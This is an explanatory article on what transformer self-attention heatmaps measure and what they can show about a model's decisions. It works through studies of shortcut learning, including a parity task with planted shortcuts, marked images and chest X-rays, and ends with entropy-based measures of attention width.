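# Self-attention heatmaps and what they can show about a transformer's decision

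## What a self-attention heatmap shows and what people infer from it

A self-attention heatmap is a picture of numbers from inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models and many image classifiers. A transformer handles its input as a sequence of small units and repeatedly mixes information from some units into others. The heatmap shows each unit's share in the mixing at one point in the computation. For a photograph, it is usually a coloured overlay that is bright where the share is large. For text, it is a set of shaded words or a square grid.

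Researchers use these heatmaps to study what a model has learned and to explain single outputs, such as why a classifier gave a photograph a particular label. The practice dates back to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*, which mentions as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and includes examples in an appendix. Whether a heatmap explains an output depends on what its numbers measure.

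### How an attention head reads

A token is one unit of a transformer's input, such as a piece of a word in a language model or a square patch in an image model. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and keeps one running vector for each position through every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far.

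Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately, and a self-attention part, which moves information between positions. The self-attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head uses the queries and keys only to set the attention weights, and the content it moves between positions comes from the value vectors.

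When a head reads from position $j$ on behalf of position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$, divides by the square root of their length $d$, and passes the resulting scores through a softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The result $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, a share between 0 and 1. The weights from one reading position in one head form an attention row and sum to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps vectors with many entries from producing very large scores, which would make the softmax hard to train.

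A row with four tokens is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the scores, after the division, are 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Weight if token A is masked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | – |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The exponentials add up to 12.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The last column shows that removing A more than doubles token B's weight, although B's score has not changed. A weight measures a token relative to the other tokens in the same row, so the same colour in two different rows need not mean the same match between query and key.

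The head then uses the row to average the value vectors, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what it takes from them and how it writes the result. A heatmap displays the $a_{ij}$ but not $v_j$ or $W_O$.

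### From an attention row to a picture

In an image classifier, the row of interest usually belongs to a special token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images by cutting each picture into patches and treating the patches as tokens. Its model, the Vision Transformer, puts a learned classification token in front of the patches. This token corresponds to no part of the image, but the final classifier takes only its final vector as input, so a heatmap normally shows how strongly the classification token attends to each patch.

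Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, give a typical procedure. They split a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, which gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patch tokens. They take the classification token's row of attention weights from each head in the last of the model's twelve layers. They drop the token's weight on itself and arrange the remaining 196 weights back into the grid. This produces one map per head, and they merge the maps by keeping the largest value at each position.

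Each step in this procedure involves a choice, and different choices produce different heatmaps from the same run. Each head in each layer has its own attention pattern, which is why *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents a tool that shows all of them on one screen. The base-size Vision Transformer has twelve layers of twelve heads. With 197 tokens, a single image produces 28,368 attention rows, 144 of which belong to the classification token. A published heatmap shows one of these rows or a blend of them.

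How the heads are combined can greatly change the heatmap. Suppose one head of twelve gives a patch a weight of 0.60 and the other eleven give it 0. The maximum over heads is 0.60 and the average is 0.05, so the patch may look bright in a heatmap of the maximum but faint in one of the average. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged over heads and then multiplied the results through all the layers, a method called attention rollout. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the source of the widely copied DINO pictures, showed the heads of the last layer without multiplying through the earlier ones.

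In a language model, the usual reading position is the last token, because the model predicts the next token from the vector there. The last token is also the only one that can read the whole text, since a mask blocks each position from reading later ones. When the model writes a long answer, it makes a new prediction for every token, and each prediction has its own row of attention weights in every head. Authors then often print the whole grid, with one row for each reading position.

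The last step in making a heatmap is to set its size and colour. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of heatmap methods, software usually enlarges the patch grid to the size of the image, either smoothly or in blocks, and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling maps the smallest weight to 0 and the largest to 1, a row whose weights all lie between 0.0050 and 0.0052 fills the entire range from dark to bright. Smooth enlargement spreads 196 values over about 50,000 pixels, so the soft contours show finer detail than the model computed.

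### Reading, use and reliance

People draw conclusions of very different strength from such a picture. In rising order:

- Reading: this head, at this reading position, read from there.
- Use: the model's computation drew on that input.
- Reliance: the decision relies on that input, in the sense that changing the input would change the decision.

The heatmap directly supports the claim about reading, because it shows the weights the head used to average the value vectors. If it shows one head at one reading position, and brighter colours always mean larger weights, then the head took a larger share of its average from the bright positions than from the dark ones. A heatmap that blends several heads or layers supports even this claim more loosely, because the blended pattern may not match what any single head read.

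To claim that the model used a patch, one needs facts that the heatmap doesn't show. A patch with a large attention weight may still add little because its value vector is small, and by the last layer the vector at a patch's position also carries information from other patches. The head's output may also be erased later. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons clear information that other layers wrote to the residual stream.

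Reliance is even further from what a heatmap shows, because a heatmap records one run on one input, and reliance depends on what would have happened with a different input. Suppose a classifier scores "dog" at 9 and "cat" at 4 for a photograph, and the dog's collar added 1 to the "dog" score. The computation used the collar, but without it "dog" would still win by 8 to 4, so the decision does not rely on it. Conversely, the decision may rely on a patch that is dark in the displayed head, because information from that patch may have reached the classification token through another head or several layers earlier.

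Published descriptions often move within a sentence from what a model reads to what it relies on. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, makes the fairly cautious claim that the weights offer some interpretability by showing which positions the model considers relevant. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) says that the maps of Vision Transformers give insight into how the models make decisions. *There is More to Attention* (2025) makes a claim about reliance, or something very close to one, when it says that explanations built on attention weights highlight the regions most influential to a prediction.

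*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) argues that, because the prediction comes from the classification token, the attention weights from that token to the patches naturally indicate how much each patch contributes to the classification. The prediction does come from that token, but the last layer makes only the last of many additions to the token's vector, and the attention weights leave out the value vectors. In the paper's own results, a blend over selected layers showed more accurately than the last layer which patches the task needed.

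Caron and colleagues trained DINO without labels, so its classification token had no class to predict. The attention maps from its last layer still traced the outlines of objects. The researchers took this as evidence about the features the model had learned, which is a reasonable reading, and they had other measurements of those features. The result also means that a heatmap can closely match an object even when there is no class decision to explain.

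The difference between what a model attends to and what it relies on matters most when the model may have learned the wrong rule. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended rule. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) gives a clear example. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. In most training examples, the largest integer had the same parity as the sum, so a model could do well by using that integer alone. To find out which rule a model had learned, they tested it on 2,048 further examples where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

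When the shortcut matched the label in 70 or 90 per cent of the training data, one-layer models averaged between 90 and 100 per cent accuracy on examples where it matched and between 1 and 20 per cent where it did not. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent. A score near zero on the second group means that the model's answers follow the shortcut, and such a model is called shortcut-trained here. A healthy model, used for comparison, still answers correctly when the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Chou and Hoang counted a model as healthy only if it answered all 2,048 examples correctly. With the shortcut holding 90 per cent of the time, 23 of 30 training runs of a two-layer, two-head model met this standard at some point in training. A healthy model may still have learned other shortcuts. Both classifications come from changing the inputs and checking the model's answers, without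 examining the attention weights.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for distinguishing the two, because an explanation can have either property without the other. A heatmap that highlights the animal in a photograph is plausible even if the classifier used something else. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter to the decision. Such a claim can be tested, for instance by erasing the parts marked as important and seeing whether the decision changes.

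### An example: does Qwen2.5-7B ignore its worked examples?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In one common form, the prompt gives several worked examples, each with a question, reasoning and an answer, before the question to solve. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such examples still help recent models with mathematics. They found little or no gain in accuracy and used attention heatmaps to investigate why.

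Cheng and colleagues picked one test problem at random from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. They gave it to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and displayed the attention weights from head 0 of the final layer. The generated tokens had low weights on the worked examples and higher weights on the instruction and question that followed them. From this they concluded that the model largely ignores the examples.

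The heatmap shows that, on this problem, head 0 of the final layer gave little weight to each token of the examples. Saying that the model "ignores" the examples is a further claim, that it does not use or rely on them. Other heads may have attended to the examples, and so may earlier layers. Because the question comes after the examples in the prompt, its tokens can take in information from the examples in early layers and carry it forward. A final-layer head that attends only to the question would then still pick up that information. Small weights also add up. If the examples ran to 1,000 tokens and each received a weight of 0.0004, the region would look uniformly cool but hold 40 per cent of the row's total weight.

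Readers also can't tell the size of a weight from its colour without undoing a transformation. The caption describes a scale of attention scores from 0 to 1, but according to the appendix, Cheng and colleagues took the logarithm of each weight, cut it off at −15 and mapped the result onto that range. A weight of 0.01 therefore appears as about 0.69. This makes small weights look larger than they are, so it cannot have produced the cool region over the examples.

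Cheng and colleagues' appendix also shows maps for every layer, averaged over heads, and these too have low weights on the examples. That weakens the objection about a single head, although an average can hide one head that attends strongly to the examples. They also noticed that a single example written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, drew slightly more attention than the ordinary ones but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. They took this as further evidence that the model disregards the examples, but it is at least as good evidence that more attention to an example need not improve accuracy.

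The paper's better evidence comes from damaging the worked examples and measuring accuracy again, without using heatmaps. The tests covered GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. One condition replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", another shuffled all the words, and a third replaced every word. In most settings accuracy did not fall significantly, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half of the tokens replaced. These experiments test reliance directly because they change the examples and observe the answers. The results support the conclusion that the content of the examples adds little to the average accuracy of these models.

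It does not show that the models ignore the examples, and other results in the same paper suggest that they do not. The examples taught the models how to lay out an answer. Under the original scoring script, which took the last number in the output as the answer, prompts with examples scored higher than prompts without them, and the advantage shrank as Cheng and colleagues blanked out more of each example. Adding eight examples also changed whether Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta, answered correctly on about one in seven of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. The examples turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones, so total errors only fell from 183 to 182. Cheng and colleagues report a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-7B. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause these changes. Some may come from the longer prompt rather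 than from what the examples say. Testing this would require comparing real examples with filler of the same length, problem by problem.

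## Comparing a shortcut-trained transformer with a healthy one

Cheng and colleagues could not tell from the heatmaps whether Qwen2.5-7B gave unusually little attention to its worked examples, because they did not know how much a model that relies on such examples would give them. Researchers can get a basis for comparison by training one model that follows a shortcut and another that does not. If the shortcut-trained model attends to the shortcut much more strongly, the gap might serve as a sign of shortcut learning in other models.

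Chou and Hoang's parity experiment from July 2026 is a fair test of this idea because they trained hundreds of models and knew where the shortcut was in every input.

### The design of the parity experiment

Each input is five integers from 0 to 19, and the task is to determine whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to use the parity of the largest integer. For 2, 6, 15, 4 and 8, the shortcut gives the right answer because the largest integer, 15, and the sum, 35, are both odd. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 7, it gives the wrong answer because the largest integer, 14, is even but the sum, 37, is odd.

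This task should suit attention heatmaps better than most real tasks. Once a model that uses the shortcut has found the largest integer, it needs only that integer's value. A model that uses the true rule needs all five values, because adding 1 to any of them flips the answer. Attention should therefore be concentrated in the first model and spread out in the second, a contrast that is seldom as clear with photographs or paragraphs.

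Chou and Hoang set the shortcut ratio, the fraction of training examples in which the shortcut gives the correct label, to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.5 the largest integer predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so there is no shortcut worth learning. They also varied the size of the model, with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer. They trained 30 models for each of the twelve combinations, using different seeds (the random starting points of training runs), for a total of 360. They trained each model for 15,000 passes through the data.

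Chou and Hoang counted a model as having learned the rule if it ever reached 100 per cent on the anti-shortcut test, the set of examples where the shortcut always fails. A run still counted if it later fell back from 100 per cent. They counted one run of a one-layer, two-head model as a failure because it only reached 99.95 per cent before collapsing to 3 per cent.

At a ratio of 0.9, where the shortcut worked in nine out of ten training examples, none of the 30 one-layer, one-head models learned the true rule, and only one of the one-layer, two-head models did. With two layers, 16 of the one-head models and 23 of the two-head models learned it. Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the models picked up the shortcut almost at once. After that, the examples it solved produced hardly any error, so the remaining tenth supplied most of the signal that adjusts the model. In the two-layer, two-head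 models, that tenth eventually produced a training signal about 17 times as large as the other nine tenths did. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer leaves room to build the rule while the first still holds the shortcut.

If they are right, the healthy models in this experiment first learned the shortcut and then moved away from it.

### Which attention weights the figures describe

Chou and Hoang's appendix on methods defines the attention figure precisely. They took the attention row of the final position in the sequence, in every head of every layer, and averaged the weight it gave to the largest integer. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer,

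$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(\ell,h)}_{\text{final},\,m}$$

where $m$ is the position of the largest integer. They excluded the start and end markers from the search for the largest value. They computed $p_{\max}$ on one fixed input in which the shortcut gives the right answer and on another in which it gives the wrong one, and every model received the same two inputs.

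In a one-layer, one-head model, $p_{\max}$ is a single weight from a single row. In a two-layer, two-head model, it averages four rows, two of them from the first layer. It therefore reflects the last layer alone only in the one-layer models, and the experiment does not show how well the last layer alone would have separated the two-layer models.

The averaging also hides differences between heads. A $p_{\max}$ of 0.224 averaged over four heads means that they give the largest integer 0.90 in total. Each head might give it about 0.22, which would suggest a model that attends to all five integers about equally, since an even split would be 0.20. Or one head might give it 0.90 and the others nothing, which would suggest that one head still uses the shortcut. The second case is plausible because Chou and Hoang report that in two-layer, two-head models, one head takes up the shortcut early while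 another develops the rule.

### The contrast in attention, and how well it sorts single models

The table below shows $p_{\max}$ at the end of training, on the input where the shortcut gives the right answer. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over seeds, followed by the number of models.

| Model | Shortcut ratio | Learned the rule | Did not learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.5 | 0.199 ± 0.132 (10) | 0.072 ± 0.066 (20) |
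| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.7 | 0.308 ± 0.034 (2) | 0.927 ± 0.035 (28) |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.9 | none | 0.987 ± 0.007 (30) |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0.5 | 0.140 ± 0.038 (3) | 0.098 ± 0.168 (27) |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0.7 | 0.147 ± 0.028 (3) | 0.677 ± 0.195 (27) |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 0.9 | 0.134 (1) | 0.776 ± 0.180 (29) |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 0.5 | 0.108 ± 0.035 (3) | 0.113 ± 0.156 (27) |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 0.7 | 0.178 ± 0.132 (8) | 0.597 ± 0.215 (22) |
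| 2 layers, 1 head | 0.9 | 0.150 ± 0.095 (16) | 0.544 ± 0.221 (14) |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.5 | none | 0.078 ± 0.103 (30) |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.7 | 0.141 ± 0.109 (13) | 0.570 ± 0.155 (17) |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | 0.224 ± 0.146 (23) | 0.623 ± 0.171 (7) |

At ratios 0.7 and 0.9, attention to the largest integer is associated with following the shortcut. Among the two-layer, two-head models at ratio 0.9, this attention was 0.623 in those that followed the shortcut and 0.224 in those that learned the rule. The same gap appears in every type of model at these two ratios wherever both outcomes occurred. The one-layer, one-head models at ratio 0.9 all followed the shortcut and had a higher figure, 0.987, but they differ from the two-layer, two-head models that learned the rule in size as well as in the rule learned. Their figure is also a single weight, while 0.224 is an average of four.

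Sorting single models by this figure is less reliable. For the two-layer, two-head models at ratio 0.9, the ranges within one standard deviation of each average are 0.08 to 0.37 and 0.45 to 0.79, which do not overlap. At two standard deviations, the ranges overlap from about 0.28 to 0.52. If each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages, at 0.42, would misclassify roughly one model in ten in each group. That is accurate enough for choosing which models to test first, but deciding whether a particular model is safe to use calls for a lower error rate. The estimate is rough because the group that did not learn the rule has only seven models.

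Some of the overlap may come from how Chou and Hoang grouped the models. They classified each model by the best score it ever reached on the anti-shortcut test, but they measured its attention at the end of training, when some models had slid back. The problem was severe in a second set of runs with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. In those runs, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models at ratio 0.9 reached 100 per cent, but only 6 kept the rule, while the other 15 fell back to nearly following the shortcut. The table comes from the runs with weaker weight decay, where Chou and Hoang also saw some models regress. A few of the high attention values in the "learned the rule" column may therefore belong to models that no longer used the rule.

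The timing of the measurement also matters at the other end of training. Chou and Hoang measured how closely each head's query–key scores tracked integer size, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when larger integers always get higher scores. At ratios of 0.7 and above, this correlation peaked between 0.95 and 0.99 in every type of model, whether or not the model later learned the rule. In the two-layer, two-head models that did learn it at ratio 0.9, the correlation then fell from 0.979 to an average of 0.682. In the one-layer, one-head models it stayed at 0.971. A heatmap made near the peak would probably have shown the same pattern in models that later learned the rule and models that never did.

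Chou and Hoang also measured how well a head's output for each integer tracked whether that integer was odd or even, which a heatmap does not show. The highest possible score is 0.867. The two-layer, two-head models scored 0.800 when their attention scores followed size most closely and 0.864 when they first learned the rule. The one-layer, one-head models went from 0.741 to 0.628. So the shortcut-trained models also encoded parity, which makes sense because the shortcut is itself a parity. The two kinds of model differed more in which integers they attended to than in what they extracted from them. A heatmap can show that difference here, but other shortcuts may not behave the same way.

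### Cases that break the pattern

At ratio 0.5 the gap disappears. All 30 two-layer, two-head models failed to learn the rule, yet they gave the largest integer only 0.078 of their attention on average, less than the average for any group of models that learned the rule. The gap reverses in the one-layer, one-head models, where those that learned the rule gave the largest integer 0.199 and those that failed gave it 0.072. The cut-off of 0.42 would classify nearly all of these failed models as healthy.

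The models at ratio 0.5 failed for a different reason. The largest integer carried no information about the label, so they had no shortcut to adopt, and they never found the rule. Low attention on the largest integer is thus evidence that a model hasn't learned one particular wrong rule, but not that it has found the right one.

Attention weights did not always show a shortcut that the models had learned. Chou and Hoang ran the same experiment with the parity of the first integer as the shortcut. At ratio 0.9, 28 of the 30 one-layer, one-head models did not learn the rule. The highest weight on the first position at any checkpoint averaged only 0.100 across seeds, although heads using this shortcut should have attended mostly to that position. The standard deviation was 0.161, so some runs went well above the average, but the weights were still far below the 0.987 on the largest integer in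 the other task. The two-layer, two-head models did show the expected pattern, with a weight on the first position that peaked at 0.671 on average and had fallen to 0.307 by the time they learned the rule.

Chou and Hoang suggest that the one-layer models implemented this shortcut through their embeddings, the vectors that initially represent each token and its position. The vectors the head reads would then already identify the first integer, so the head would not need to give it a high attention weight. They say this interpretation fits the data but do not test it directly. Whatever the mechanism, someone looking for bright weights on the first position would have missed the shortcut in most of these models.

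An ablation, which switches off part of a model to see how its output changes, gives some further evidence. Chou and Hoang set the attention output to zero in the one-layer, one-head models trained at ratio 0.9, and accuracy on the anti-shortcut test rose by 0.42 (standard deviation 0.16). In the two-layer, two-head models that had learned the rule, the same operation lowered accuracy by 0.28 (standard deviation 0.30). Both numbers come from their discussion of the first-position shortcut, so they should not be read as a test of the 0.987 figure, which comes from the largest-integer task.

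The rise of 0.42 shows that the wrong answers depended on information that came through attention. They take it as a sign that attention was implementing a harmful shortcut, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. These models start near zero on the anti-shortcut test, so adding 0.42 brings them roughly to the level of guessing. In a model with one layer and one head, information about the other integers can reach the final position only through attention. Zeroing attention removes that information, so one would expect guessing whatever rule the head had implemented. The rise does not show that the model had learned any of the true rule, or that the information came from the first integer. An increase to well above 50 per cent would have been more informative, because it would have meant that the rest of the model could work out the right answer once attention stopped interfering.

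The ablation shows that the shortcut-trained models needed attention to produce their answers, even though their attention weights did not single out the integer that those answers followed. The average fall of 0.28 in the healthy models is harder to interpret because its standard deviation is larger than the average itself, so the ablation had little or no effect in some models.

Chou and Hoang also applied a stricter test to individual heads. They called a head robust if zeroing it reduced accuracy both where the shortcut was right and where it was wrong, and if patching worked in both directions between the two kinds of example. Patching means copying an internal activation from one run into another to test its effect on the output. When the two-layer models learned the rule, between 96 and 100 per cent of their heads were robust. By the end of training this had fallen to between 63 and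 67 per cent, which fits the regression described above. But a robust head was not enough. Among the one-layer, two-head models at ratio 0.9, nine developed a robust head but only one model learned the rule.

These head tests intervene on the model, but the attention figures do not. Chou and Hoang describe the link between $p_{\max}$ and the outcome as "an association, not an intervention", because they never forced the weight down to see whether a model would then learn the rule. They also treat most of their account of the mechanism as correlational, and usually say only that the data are consistent with it.

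### A marked corner in photographs

The comparison is simpler with images, because a researcher can place a shortcut at a known spot and check whether a heatmap highlights that spot. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) does this with photographs of cats and cars, as a classroom demonstration rather than a full study. The book is a set of lecture notes with code, which Birchfield says an AI model wrote under his direction.

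Birchfield trained a small network on 300 images of each class, then trained a second network on the same images with a white 5-by-5-pixel square added to the top-left corner of every car image. Both are convolutional networks, an older design for images that has no attention weights, so the heatmaps are based on gradients, which measure how the score for a class would respond to small changes. A saliency map measures this for each pixel of the image. Grad-CAM measures it for each channel of a late layer, weights the channels by the results, and adds the weighted channels into a coarser map.

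For each test image, Birchfield checked whether the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the square where the marker belongs.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Saliency peak in the corner | Grad-CAM peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marker | Clean | 86.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Without marker | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| With marker on cars | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
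| With marker on cars | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The second network's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points when the marker was absent, which shows that it relied on the marker. The network trained without markers lost 3 points when one was added. Both kinds of heatmap are consistent with this behaviour, and on marked images they distinguish the two networks almost perfectly.

Heatmaps of clean images need more careful interpretation. Grad-CAM still peaked in the corner 92 per cent of the time, although no marker was there. Birchfield considers this a strength, since the map reveals the shortcut even in an image that lacks it. That helps an auditor who wants to know what the network has learned, but a bright patch on an empty corner is confusing at best for someone who wants to know why the network labelled a particular clean photograph a cat. The heatmap cannot show whether the marker's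 absence counted in favour of "cat" or the patch reflects a general tendency of the network that had no effect on this answer.

Birchfield removed the shortcut but did not test the networks with the marker on cats, where it would point to the wrong answer. The marked test set almost certainly has the marker on cars only, because a network that takes the marker to mean "car" could hardly score 98 per cent if the cats carried it too. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) includes such a condition in a similar experiment. It describes networks trained with a patch on some of the dog images, then tested on dogs without the patch and on ships with it. Accuracy on both fell as the share of patched dogs in the training data rose.

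### What a sound comparison needs

Chou and Hoang's results suggest several conditions for comparing attention heatmaps, and other studies of shortcuts support them. First, researchers should use the models' answers to label them "shortcut-trained" or "healthy". Otherwise, the heatmaps would be used to confirm a classification they had helped to make. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) sets out such a protocol for text classifiers. Researchers insert a token that determines the label into some of the training examples, then train one model on the original data and another of the same architecture on the mixture. Before they look at any explanation, they check that both models do about equally well on ordinary text and that the second one follows the inserted token. The regressions in the parity experiment suggest that this check should also use the same version of the model as the heatmap.

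The models should also have the same architecture, because an average over four heads and a single head's weight are different quantities, even when both are plotted on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's size also doesn't show whether it is healthy. In a variant of the parity task with three possible labels, Chou and Hoang found the reverse of their main result. Half of the one-layer, one-head models learned the rule in their best condition, while no type of two-layer model had more than 8 successes out of 30.

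Both models need the same inputs, since an attention weight depends on everything else in the row. For each image, *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) computes the distance between the explanation map from a model trained on clean data and the map from a shortcut-trained model. A larger distance means that the explanation method may be able to reveal the shortcut. But the distance alone doesn't show that the shortcut caused it, because two clean models with different seeds would also produce different maps. The distance between those two maps is the natural baseline.

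Models trained from different seeds can differ substantially. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines heads that attend to the previous token in such models, using small language models. These heads appeared at a similar time in training, after about a thousand steps, but in different places in the network. Layer 3, head 2 may therefore have different functions in two models. If a researcher compares one shortcut-trained model with one healthy model, head by head, any difference might come from the shortcut or from where the heads happened to form. With 30 models of each kind, the researcher can check whether the difference between the groups exceeds the differences within them.

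Researchers also have to know where the shortcut is. Chou and Hoang could compute $p_{\max}$ only because they had chosen the largest integer as the shortcut. In practice, the shortcut is often what an auditor is trying to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted artifacts, then tested whether a range of explanation methods would reveal the artifacts to a user who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for artifacts without a visible location, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the input also sometimes indicated reliance on an artifact that the model did not use. The study did not focus on attention heatmaps, but an auditor using one faces the same problem.

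Finally, the inputs should include versions with the shortcut, versions without it and, where possible, versions in which it points to the wrong answer. A study of chest X-rays shows what can go wrong without these conditions. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched the 144 heads of a base-size Vision Transformer for unusually concentrated attention and found one that stood out. On an X-ray with text stamped in the top-left corner, this head gave 0.346 of its attention to a single patch of that text, compared with about 0.005 per patch if attention were spread evenly. In 123 of 200 X-rays, it gave patches in that corner more than twice as much attention on average as patches in the centre.

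The model that produced this heatmap had been trained on ordinary photographs and had not yet seen an X-ray, so its attention to the corner could not be a shortcut learned from medical data. A reader who saw only the heatmap would probably conclude that the model had learned to diagnose from hospital labels. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then trained all its layers on X-rays, and the number of images with the corner pattern went from 123 to 125 out of 200. They suggest that training on X-rays may entrench the pattern, but a change of two images is too small to support that.

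When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Its attention to the lungs rose by about half in the images that had shown the corner pattern and hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that the text in the corner draws the head's attention. To find out whether diagnoses depended on the text, they switched off the head in a classifier already trained on X-rays. About 5 per cent of the diagnoses changed, both in images with the corner pattern and in images without it. Switching off two more heads changed 9.8 per cent of diagnoses in images with the pattern and 11.7 per cent in the others.

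Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other heads must carry the same information, so removing three makes no specific difference. That could be true, but the numbers would be the same if the classifier did not rely on the corner text at all. They could have tested which explanation was right by giving the classifier the X-rays with and without the text and counting how many diagnoses changed, then doing the same with a classifier trained on X-rays with the text removed. They name training with and without the text, on datasets of equal size, as the most important next experiment.

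## What narrow and wide attention can mean

An auditor who does not know where a shortcut is can still see whether a model's attention is narrow, with most of the weight on a few tokens, or wide, with the weight spread over many. The measure of width and the number of tokens the intended rule needs determine whether the auditor can safely treat narrow attention as a sign that the model follows a single cue, or wide attention as a sign that it considers the whole input.

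### Measuring the width of a row

The usual measure is Shannon entropy. For an attention row with weights $a_1, \dots, a_N$,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \ln a_j$$

where a weight of zero adds nothing. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all the weights are equal. The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is easier to interpret. It gives the effective number of tokens: an even row over that many tokens would have the same entropy.

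| Five-token row | Weights | Entropy | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.2 on each token | 1.609 | 5 |
| Narrow | 0.987 on one token, 0.00325 on each of the others | 0.087 | 1.09 |

The weight of 0.987 is the average that the one-layer, one-head parity models gave to the largest integer when the shortcut held 90 per cent of the time. In the narrow row, the four minor tokens share only 1.3 per cent of the weight but supply about 85 per cent of the entropy. This sensitivity to small weights becomes a problem with long inputs. If one token has half the weight and 1,000 others share the rest evenly, the effective number is 63, although a single token dominates the row. Some researchers therefore also count how many tokens it takes to reach a fixed share of the weight. In this example, one token reaches half.

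Entropy also needs an adjustment for input length, because its maximum grows with the number of tokens. An even row has an entropy of 1.61 over five tokens and 6.91 over 1,000. When a language model writes a long answer, each new token can read from more positions than the one before, so entropy tends to rise even if the model is no less selective. The usual correction divides by the maximum:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\ln N}$$

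After normalisation, an even row scores 1 at any length. But the normalised score is not the fraction of tokens the head attends to. A row with an effective number of 50 scores 0.85 if the input has 100 tokens and 0.42 if it has 10,000. Raw entropy better indicates how many tokens a head attends to, while normalised entropy better indicates how selective it is among the tokens available.

Leaving a token out of the calculation can change the effective number even more. Some rows are narrow only because of an attention sink, a position that gets a lot of attention weight but supplies little content. If a sink takes 0.9 of the weight and 100 other tokens share the rest evenly, the effective number is 2.2 with the sink and 100 without it.

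### What averaging over heads hides

Suppose four heads process a four-token input, and each head puts all its weight on a different token. Each head's row has an effective number of 1. The average of the four rows gives each token a weight of 0.25, so a heatmap of the average is even and has an effective number of 4. Four heads that each spread their weight equally over all the tokens would produce the same heatmap.

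The order of the steps matters. In this example, computing the entropy of each head and then averaging gives 0, while averaging the weights first gives $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Averaging the weights first never gives a lower figure than averaging the entropies, and with twelve heads it can make the effective number up to twelve times as large. Averaging maps over many photographs has the same effect. A model that attends only to the animal in each photograph will have a wide average map if the animals stand in different places.

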